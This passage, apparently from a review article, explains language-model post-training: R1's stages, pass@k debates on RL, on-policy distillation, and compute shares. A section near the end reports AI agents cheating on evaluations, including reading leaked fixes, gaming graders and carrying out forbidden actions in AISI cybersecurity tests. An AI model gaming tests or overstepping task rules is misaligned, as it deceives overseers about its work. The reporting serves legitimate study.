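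R1-Zero was hard to read, often mixed Chinese and English, and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand demonstrations. These began as R1-Zero's own correct answers, which human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote in a readable, conversational style.
2. It ran RL with verifiable rewards, adding a reward for the share of words in the right language.
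3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, then fine-tuned the base model afresh on all of them.
4. It ran RL again, using verifiable rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
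|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, judged by a model) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

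The first demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions and much worse at competition mathematics. RL then recovered most of the loss on AIME, but R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. The demonstrations therefore seem to have reduced the model's performance on some of the hardest problems.

The final stage improved the model mostly on general requests, where the reward came partly from reward models. DeepSeek used reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In longer runs with them, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, the same overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured.

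Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain R1's results. On AIME 2025, which took place after its training, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%.

DeepSeek also compared RL with imitation in a smaller model. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples. The smaller model could evidently learn to reason much better than RL had taught it to. This raises the possibility that RL mostly brings out what a base model can already do.

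### More reliable or more able?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested that possibility by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

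An invented example shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A on half its attempts and problem B on 2% of them. RL raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers the rate on B to 0.1%. The average score on one attempt rises from 26% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves B only 23% of the time, so the average falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

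Something similar happened when Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

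They found the same crossover in models that other groups had trained for mathematics and programming, and in one they trained themselves on geometry questions with images. On AIME 2024, one trained model could solve 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model could solve. On a set of programming problems, the trained model gained the ability to solve one and lost the ability to solve four.

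Because a model could guess a correct answer in 256 attempts, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

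The base model also gave the trained model's answers fairly high probability, similar to what it gave its own most typical answers. This supports the view that RL selects from solutions the base model can already produce, but the evidence comes from only two problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models more efficient at finding answers within the base model's range but doesn't extend that range. Imitating a stronger model did extend it, as a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

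Their case is strong for the models they tested, but the run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. They leave open whether much more training would let a model do things its base model can't. ProRL (2025) became one of the main pieces of evidence that it can. It trained for longer under careful controls and made progress on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models did badly on.

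### Controlled experiments

Nobody outside the laboratory that made a commercial base model knows exactly what it was trained on, so it is hard to say whether a skill is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own models on data they generated. The data consisted of arithmetic word problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as the number of elephants in one valley and the total number of animals in a zoo. They could set the number of operations in each problem and change the story without changing the arithmetic. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

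They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on problems of various lengths. On problems of up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by as much as 42 percentage points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could almost never solve.

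The two sides had tested models on different kinds of tasks. Yue and colleagues used ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while work that reported new abilities often used tasks that pretraining covers only lightly.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the pretraining data. When a second kind of story made up none of the data, or only 0.1%, RL could not carry the skill over to it. When simple two-operation examples of that kind of story made up 1% of the data, RL could build on them to solve problems with 20 operations. RL seems able to combine basic skills into longer solutions, but only if the model has already learned those skills.

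The last variable they tested was mid-training, a stage of further next-token prediction on material close to what RL will use. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for mid-training and a little for RL gave the most reliable answers on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while a larger share of RL did better on problems well beyond it.

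This is the clearest evidence that RL can add abilities, because the researchers knew what was in the models' pretraining data. But the models were tiny and the problems neatly structured. Real pretraining data has no clear cutoff at ten operations, and a developer can only estimate the limits of a large model's abilities.

### Why the many-attempt score falls

The decline in pass@256 may be weaker evidence about new abilities than it first appears. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the model's answers on a few approaches and make rare solutions to other problems rarer. Since GRPO learns only from problems with at least one success,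 most of its updates come from problems the model could already solve within 256 attempts.

The argument is slightly too strong. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will include a success. Reinforcing that success would help, because the model's pass@256 on the problem is only 23%. But experiments broadly support the argument. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised the average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

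They also tracked individual problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, while a larger number that the base model could solve became unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO's weights are all zero when every attempt fails, but Chen and colleagues give each failure a reward of −1, which can push the model away from its failed answers and towards others.

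*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance of gains and losses. After GRPO training, the model lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. A model can therefore solve a fair number of new problems even when its average falls slightly.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined RL with a very small amount of imitation. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, ran GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Because the method used a teacher's solutions, the result is weak evidence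 about RL alone, but it suggests that a few well-chosen demonstrations can greatly extend what RL achieves.

Researchers have also studied how RL changes models internally. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link with reasoning was near zero early in RL and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as reasoning behaviours that RL created from scratch. These findings are compatible, since the first concerns arithmetic errors and the second concerns a small group of features among many that RL only strengthened.

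### Where the evidence agrees

Nearly all of these studies agree that RLVR makes a model better at problems it could already sometimes solve, that ordinary RLVR training loses some rare solutions, and that a model learns little through RL from problems it always fails. They disagree about the problems in between, where the controlled experiments and the tracking of individual problems favour the view that RL can add solutions. Ordinary RLVR mainly strengthens reliable solutions, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that training should treat preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate jobs.

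The distinction between reliability and ability is also less clear on long tasks, because making each step more reliable can let a model complete tasks it practically never could before. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and RL raises the success rate at each step from 90% to 99%. The base model would have less than a 1% chance of completing the task even once in 256 attempts, while the trained model would complete it on 37% of first attempts. Tests built from short mathematics problems would show little of this effect, and the models that Yue, Chen and Cai and their colleagues trained themselves had no more than about 8 billion parameters, so their results are a poor guide to the limits of RL in the largest systems.

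### Passing the test without doing the task

A verifiable reward is only as good as its test. If the only test of a sorting program is whether it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 will pass. DeepSeek had to make its own tests for over 7,000 programming problems because the contest websites don't publish theirs. It had a model write candidate tests, threw out any that correct programs failed, and kept those that caught incorrect programs.

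Checking only the final answer to a mathematical problem has a similar weakness, since a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues reduced this weakness by also rewarding correct steps, which improved pass@1 on their longer problems by 4 to 5%. This was possible because a program had generated every problem along with its correct steps. DeepSeek tried using a model to judge steps in ordinary mathematics but gave up, partly because steps were hard to define and partly because the policy learned to exploit the model that judged them.

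Agents that can use a computer have many more ways to cheat. The US standards agency NIST describes agents that solve benchmark tasks by finding information they were not supposed to have. In some attempts at SWE-bench Verified, for example, the agent found information about the fix instead of working it out.

Every frontier model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It used another model to read the record of each attempt, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor misses some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out.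 Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

AISI's tests don't isolate the effect of RL, since these models also went through other kinds of training. But RL very likely played a part, because a reward that depends only on passing a test reinforces cheating whenever cheating works.

Even a low rate of cheating would matter in a heavily used model. An agent that completed 1,000 tasks a day and cheated on 1% of them would cheat about ten times a day. AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same, because a more capable model may find ways of cheating that do more harm and are harder to detect.

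## How the stages are ordered and weighted in a full training run

A developer who combines prediction, imitation and reward in one model has to choose their order, divide the computing power among them, and prevent training for one skill from damaging another. DeepSeek's V4 models are a useful example because *DeepSeek-V4* describes the whole training run.

### DeepSeek-V4 from start to finish

DeepSeek divided V4-Pro's 33 trillion pretraining tokens into batches of up to 94.4 million, so pretraining took at least 350,000 gradient steps. It lengthened the training passages in stages from about 4,000 tokens to a million. It filtered out web pages that programs had generated in bulk, because training on too much of this text can make a model worse, and it favoured long documents such as scientific papers. At each position, the model had to predict both the next token and the one after it,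 and for most of the run the loss on the second prediction counted 0.3 times as much as the loss on the first.

During mid-training, the further stage of next-token prediction, DeepSeek added agentic data (typically records of tasks carried out with tools) to improve the model's coding. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on one of its models, Moonshot AI describes using about 700 billion tokens for mid-training, on long texts, long videos and worked reasoning, compared with 15 trillion for the main stage of pretraining.

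This blurs the line between prediction and imitation, because a worked solution in the mid-training data is a demonstration in all but name.

DeepSeek then trained separate specialists for several fields, including mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. Each began with SFT on demonstrations from its field and continued with GRPO, the RL method used to train R1. DeepSeek also trained different specialists for three levels of reasoning effort. It varied the penalty for long answers and the maximum length allowed, so that some specialists answer at once and others reason at great length.

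During large-scale RL, DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one. Restarting unfinished answers from scratch would make the model train mostly on short ones, because long answers are more likely to be interrupted. If the risk of interruption is 10% per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 90% chance of finishing uninterrupted, and a 10,000-token answer only 35%. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model generates it and resumes from the same place.

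In the last stage of training V4, DeepSeek combined more than ten specialist models into one by on-policy distillation. This completely replaced the mixed RL stage used for V3.2, in which one model was trained on many kinds of task together.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. In the older, off-policy kind, the teacher writes the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for every position in that answer. DeepSeek's loss is

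L = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π‖πᵢ)

where π is the student, πᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ is the weight given to that specialist. The aim is for the student to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code.

The method fits the update rule that prediction, imitation and RL share. Each token the student writes gets the weight

w = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

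The weight is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that a developer whose RL code already has a KL penalty can implement this by changing one line to replace the reference model with the teacher.

The three answers A, B and C can also stand for possible next tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the student generates A, the weight is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79; the weight is −1.10 for B and +2.08 for C. If training compares all three probabilities at once, one step of size 1 raises the probability of C from 0.10 to 0.16, even if the student never generates C. An average RL step of the same size, with a reward for C alone, raises it from 0.10 to 0.11, and a step of that size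 on a demonstration of C raises it to 0.31.

A demonstration is still stronger, but it only teaches the student what to do in situations the teacher reaches. On-policy distillation guides the student at every token, as imitation does, and in situations that the student's own choices lead to, as RL does. DAgger also combined these, and Thinking Machines Lab names it as an inspiration. The main difference is that DAgger's expert supplies one action, while a teacher model supplies a probability for every token. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that ordinary imitation would be weakest at this job, because a student that has to cover every field will often drift into errors that the specialists' answers never contain.

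The best-known evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3, whose developers tried both methods on a small model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces their figures:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
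| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The saving applies to anyone who already has a good teacher, but the 1,800 hours don't include training that teacher, which usually takes a lot of RL. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% on AIME after imitating answers to 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by further imitation would have taken around 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing, but it got that estimate by extrapolating well beyond its data.

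On-policy distillation needs earlier imitation. If the student gives C a one-in-a-million chance, the push towards C is about 15 times as strong as in RL, but only about one 65,000th as strong as from a demonstration. Developers therefore use SFT or mid-training first, to get the student into the region where the teacher's probabilities are useful.

The method's loss also looks only at the next token, so it does not measure whether the whole answer is right. Thinking Machines Lab gave a 4-billion-parameter student a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The larger teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it.

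Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. But if a coding specialist has learned to cheat on its tests, a student that matches it closely will cheat too. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a run that combined seven specialists while the programs that check answers were switched off, so nothing at that step would have stopped the student from copying a teacher's fault.

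### Specialists or one mixed run

With mixed RL, a skill learned in one field is immediately available in the others. *K2-Horizon* (2026) acknowledges this advantage (the model isn't one of Moonshot's Kimi models, despite its name). Its developers still chose specialists because they didn't want to spend time keeping a mixed run stable. Each specialist also needs less computing, and different teams can train them on different clusters with settings that suit the field. These reasons are partly organisational, which seems to explain why the approach spread so fast.

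Specialist models can also separate conflicting goals. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two specialists, one for reasoning and agent work and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The developers could test each before combining them. InstructGPT's designers, by contrast, had to balance such goals within a single reward.

NVIDIA changed its method between two models released a couple of months apart. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes SFT followed by three consecutive RL stages, on verifiable rewards, software engineering and human feedback. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that, for this larger model, NVIDIA added specialised teachers and repeated rounds of on-policy distillation instead of relying only on consecutive RL stages. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) puts the number of teachers at more than ten. When RL stages run one after another, a model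 can lose earlier skills during later stages, as the Minecraft agents did. Distilling all the fields together should reduce that risk.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's information to use. V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for all of them. Motif 3's developers use only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. This uses far fewer computing resources, but DeepSeek considers it noisy and often unstable. In the example with three tokens, a single draw gives −1.79, −1.10 or +2.08, while the full comparison always gives the exact average, −1.20. To save memory, DeepSeek stores the teacher's last internal state, a list of 7,168 numbers for V4-Pro, and computes the probabilities from it when needed.

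The size of the teachers is another obstacle. Solar Open 2 had twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each, and they couldn't all fit on the processors at once, so its developers kept one loaded at a time and swapped in the others as needed. Because each answer goes to only one teacher, adding teachers doesn't increase the computing needed for teaching.

It isn't settled whether this final training is needed. K2-Horizon's developers combined their specialists by merging the parameters directly, which DeepSeek says often makes a model worse. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a more careful way to merge. For a single linear layer, matching the specialists' outputs is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which can be computed from only a few hundred of each specialist's own answers. In a test with two specialists, the merged model was close to each and more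 accurate on average than either. The method works only for specialists that share a base model, and combining two is easier than combining ten or more, as DeepSeek did, because one set of parameters has to match fewer conflicting outputs.

Some developers still use joint RL. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several RL stages that train the model on instruction following, human preferences, tool use and safety together under a shared reward framework.

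### Moonshot's three versions

Moonshot's models went from joint RL to distilled specialists in about a year. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot then created a large set of synthetic tool-use demonstrations by generating tools, agents and tasks, and checking the agents' results. In the single joint RL stage that followed, programs scored the tasks they could, and the model judged its own outputs on more open-ended tasks against written criteria.

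Kimi K2.5 added images and video. To prepare the model for RL, Moonshot used SFT on text alone, rather than the conventional fine-tuning on visual demonstrations. Text-only SFT worked better in Moonshot's preliminary experiments, and adding visual demonstrations designed by people hurt performance on new tasks. The developers suspect that joint pretraining had already tied images to text, and that good visual demonstrations were too scarce. RL on visual tasks then improved text scores as well. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%, and GPQA Diamond from 84.3% to 86.4%. These gains are small, but the usual worry is that training on images will make a model worse at text.

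Moonshot also taught K2.5 to split a job among several copies of a model working in parallel. The reward for the copy in charge was

r = λ₁ · (starting helpers) + λ₂ · (helpers finishing their tasks) + (quality of the result)

Without the first term, the model tended to do everything itself. With only the first and third, it could earn reward by starting many helpers with no useful work to do, so Moonshot added the second. It then reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the quality of the result earned reward. The first two terms work like the hand-written rewards in Dota 2, and removing them limits how long the model can earn reward by gaming them.

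For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot trained nine specialist models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of effort each, and distilled them into one model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Training and evaluation used 51.2 million sandboxes. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, and attributes the gain to combined changes in architecture, data and training methods. The effect of switching to specialists can't be separated out from that figure.

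### Who supplies the examples and the judgments

People wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, but many demonstrations now come from other models. *K2-V2* (2025), for instance, describes SFT data generated by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort.

Models have also taken over some of the judging from people. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced human comparisons of harmlessness with a short list of written principles and a model to apply them. The model being trained answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices in the usual way. People still supplied the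 comparisons for helpfulness.

DeepSeek-V4 goes further and drops the conventional reward model. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek prepares rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. The policy itself reasons about each answer and then scores it, and RL trains both its scoring and its writing. DeepSeek says this took only a small, varied set of human annotations and gives very robust scores.

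This clearly saves labour, but the robustness is harder to accept without a test against human judgments, because a judge that shares all its parameters with the writer probably misses the same errors. If the model misclassifies an unsound argument as sound, it may both write the argument and reward it. A rubric helps when it names the specific thing to check.

| Part of training | Early form | Recent form |
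|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Answers written by InstructGPT's contractors | Largely model-written, as in *K2-V2* and *Kimi K2* |
| Judgments of quality | Human comparisons and a reward model | Models that apply rubrics or principles, as in *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Practice | One game, or one text browser | Many environments, 21 of them in *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Protecting earlier skills | A KL penalty towards an imitator, in AlphaStar | Separate specialists, distilled into one model |

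People are still involved in training. The three RL stages for Nemotron 3 Super end with human feedback, and A.X K2's developers list human preferences among the goals of RL. Much of the remaining human work is building tasks. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on RL. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Barber and Denain) draws on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build such tasks. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, but demand is growing for office tasks such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The interviewees worried most about models gaming the graders, and found it hard to maintain quality as the number of task builders grew. A person who once wrote good answers may now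 write the problem and the method for grading it, and one careless line there can skew thousands of attempts.

### What the closed laboratories disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose far less about their training. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic lists public web data, licensed data, data from contractors and consenting users, and synthetic data, and mentions RL from human and AI feedback. OpenAI lists similar sources in its card for GPT-5 (August 2025) and says that RL teaches its reasoning models to think before answering. In the card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), Google also says that the model is a mixture of experts and that its RL uses problem-solving and theorem-proving data.

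These cards confirm that all three companies use the same broad ingredients as the open developers. They leave out the number of parameters and training tokens, the order of the post-training stages and the amount of computing used for each, so an outsider can't tell from them whether Anthropic or OpenAI distils specialists as DeepSeek does.

### How much of the computing goes to RL

In InstructGPT, RL used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining. RL for R1-Zero cost $202,000 at $2 per processor hour, or 101,000 hours. DeepSeek had reported about 2.66 million hours for pretraining the base model, so RL used roughly 4% as many. A.X K2's developers used 8.2 trillion of their 8.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, leaving about 3.5% for all later stages.

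Some companies use much more computing for RL. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that RL for its Composer 1.5 model took more computing than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Digital Applied concludes that post-training now exceeds pretraining at the frontier laboratories generally. One coding model is weak evidence for that, because a company that wants a specialist in programming has good reason to start from a modest base and put most of its computing into RL.

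RL's share also depends on how one counts a base model that several products share. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, and credits 18 months of progress to post-training and RL alone. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL for three successive models takes 10, 30 and 60, RL makes up 38% of the total for the last model and its base, but half of the total for all three models and their shared base.

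The split between pretraining and RL also depends on whether it is measured in processor hours or arithmetic operations. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that processors reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL, because so much of RL is spent generating text. The same number of operations could therefore take anywhere from 0.75 to 7 times as many hours in RL. At the middle of both ranges it takes twice as many, so a company that divided its processor hours equally would still do two thirds of the arithmetic in pretraining. These shares leave out failed and exploratory RL runs, and according to the same paper, final runs account for a minority of what companies spend on computing for research and development.

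There is good evidence that RL made up a few percent of training for the open models of 2025, and that it was roughly on par with pretraining for at least one large model. Any precise percentage for the strongest closed models of late 2026 would be a guess. The trend is clearer, since developers, data suppliers and analysts all describe RL as the part that is growing.

### Moving feedback into pretraining

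Developers usually train a model to imitate web text first and then try to suppress the unwanted parts. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues questioned this order in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They trained models from scratch and compared five ways of using feedback during pretraining. The best was conditional training, which put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment of text, based on a score for toxicity, leaked personal data or badly formatted code. The model still learned from the bad text but learned to associate it with the "bad" marker, and users then prompted the model with the "good" marker. Conditional training cut unwanted output by up to a factor of ten while largely preserving the model's abilities, and it did better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. Despite the paper's title, programs scored the text, and the models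 had only about as many parameters as GPT-1.

Later work has tested larger models. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues filtered harmful text, rewrote some of it with explanations of the danger, and added examples of refusals. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues simply removed text on dangerous biology. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted attempts to teach the subject back through up to 300 million tokens of further training. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering is much less protective for an agent with web access.

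Pretraining text about AI also seems to affect how a model behaves. Cameron Tice and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, and their measure of misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. The effect weakened after post-training but didn't disappear. The measure used test questions, so it is less certain how such a model would behave as an agent over a long task.

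RL itself can also move earlier. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Qingxiu Dong and colleagues had a model reason before predicting the next token of ordinary text, and rewarded it when the prediction was right. The text supplies the answer, so nobody has to write a test. But they started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason, which makes the name a little generous. Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA applied a related method, RLP (2025), to base models. Their reward for a thought is

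r = log p(next token | text and thought) − log p(next token | text)

If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is 1.39. A thought that lowers the probability gets a negative reward. Every position can therefore give a graded signal, which partly avoids the exploration problem.

The method is difficult to use throughout pretraining because it takes so much computation. Generating a 500-token thought before each of V4-Pro's 33 trillion pretraining tokens would mean generating more than 16 quadrillion tokens. Developers could instead limit the method to selected passages, most plausibly in mid-training, where they already choose the text with RL in mind.

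## The claim that existing techniques only need scaling up

Nearly every technique in these recipes derives from one that existed before 2022. In July 2022, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued that developers might already have all the basic techniques they needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up science and technology enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra called the training approach "human feedback on diverse tasks". The argument covers both what such training could achieve and how the resulting model might behave.

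### Cotra's premises

In Cotra's scenario, a company named Magma trains a model named Alex to do the desk work of a scientist. Alex sees a computer screen and presses keys. It first learns to predict many kinds of data, then to imitate what a person would do at the keyboard. RL follows, on tasks ranging from mathematics and games to software and business advice, with rewards from people, programs or other models. The case for thinking this could work runs as follows:

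1. Prediction, imitation, human feedback and automatic rewards had each helped to train leading models.
2. A developer can apply them in turn to one model.
3. Existing models differ from a transformative one in the diversity and difficulty of their tasks, the scale and quality of their data, and the size and architecture of the network. They do not differ in basic technique.
4. A team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and money for a great deal of human labour could therefore start at once.

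Cotra called this plausible but did not defend the key assumption that the method would scale far enough, because the essay was mainly about what would follow if it did. Cotra thought slower progress more likely, with more specialised models that companies improve over years of use, and put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%.

Cotra excluded two kinds of method from this baseline because nobody had yet used them to train a leading model. The first is feedback on a model's internal computation instead of its actions. Researchers might reward a model based on its internal states, or penalise long deliberation on the theory that lying takes more thought. The second is advanced forms of debate and similar schemes, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems well enough to prevent deception. Simple versions of these schemes could count as baseline,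 and Cotra mentioned WebGPT as a possible example.

### Combining the techniques

The historical premise is sound, though the leading models of 2022 excelled in different fields. Neither AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, nor InstructGPT, which could write summaries, could do the other's task.

Developers have since made the combination routine. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, presents pretraining, mid-training or SFT, and RL as the three stages of training a model, with RL now running across about a million environments. Beam's developers pretrained their model on 6,144 processors for just under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 processors for four weeks. During RL, the model made over 100 million attempts, roughly 20 times as many as R1-Zero and 400 times as many as InstructGPT. Lambert judges that, on balance, RL now uses more computing than pretraining,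 much of it to generate the attempts.

Combining the training stages took more than running them in sequence, however. Training for one skill damaged others, and several developers now train specialist models separately and distil them into one. The description of stages applied in turn to one model fits InstructGPT better than DeepSeek-V4.

The claim that a team could have started in 2022 is harder to judge. R1-Zero's reward required nothing new, and its RL algorithm simplified one from 2017. But the same kind of training failed on DeepSeek's smaller models, and in 2022 it might have failed on much larger ones too, since their pretraining included less worked reasoning. Cotra also assumes that the team has a suitable network and all the tasks it can pay for, and developers have spent much of the time since 2022 working out which networks and tasks are suitable.

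Researchers can also know the components of a new method without knowing which ones to combine. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of the transformer in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism.

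### New techniques or variants of old ones

Three later developments could count against Cotra: long reasoning trained by RL, AI judges, and on-policy distillation.

Long reasoning is arguably new, since no leading language model of early 2022 had learned by trial and error to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. Learning to do so made R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics. It also let developers use more computing power on each answer, as well as on training. But the training update is still the 1992 REINFORCE rule with a limit on step size, and the reasoning consists of ordinary tokens. In *STaR*, published a few months before Cotra's essay, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had already fine-tuned a language model on its own successful reasoning.

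Cotra's scenario already included AI judges, since it listed the outputs of other models among the possible sources of reward. The best argument that they are new is that they change the source of the standard used to grade answers. Every reward in InstructGPT's training derived from people's choices, whereas DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers against a rubric. AI judges would belong with the advanced methods that Cotra excluded if they let people reliably supervise models more capable than themselves, but nobody has shown that they do.

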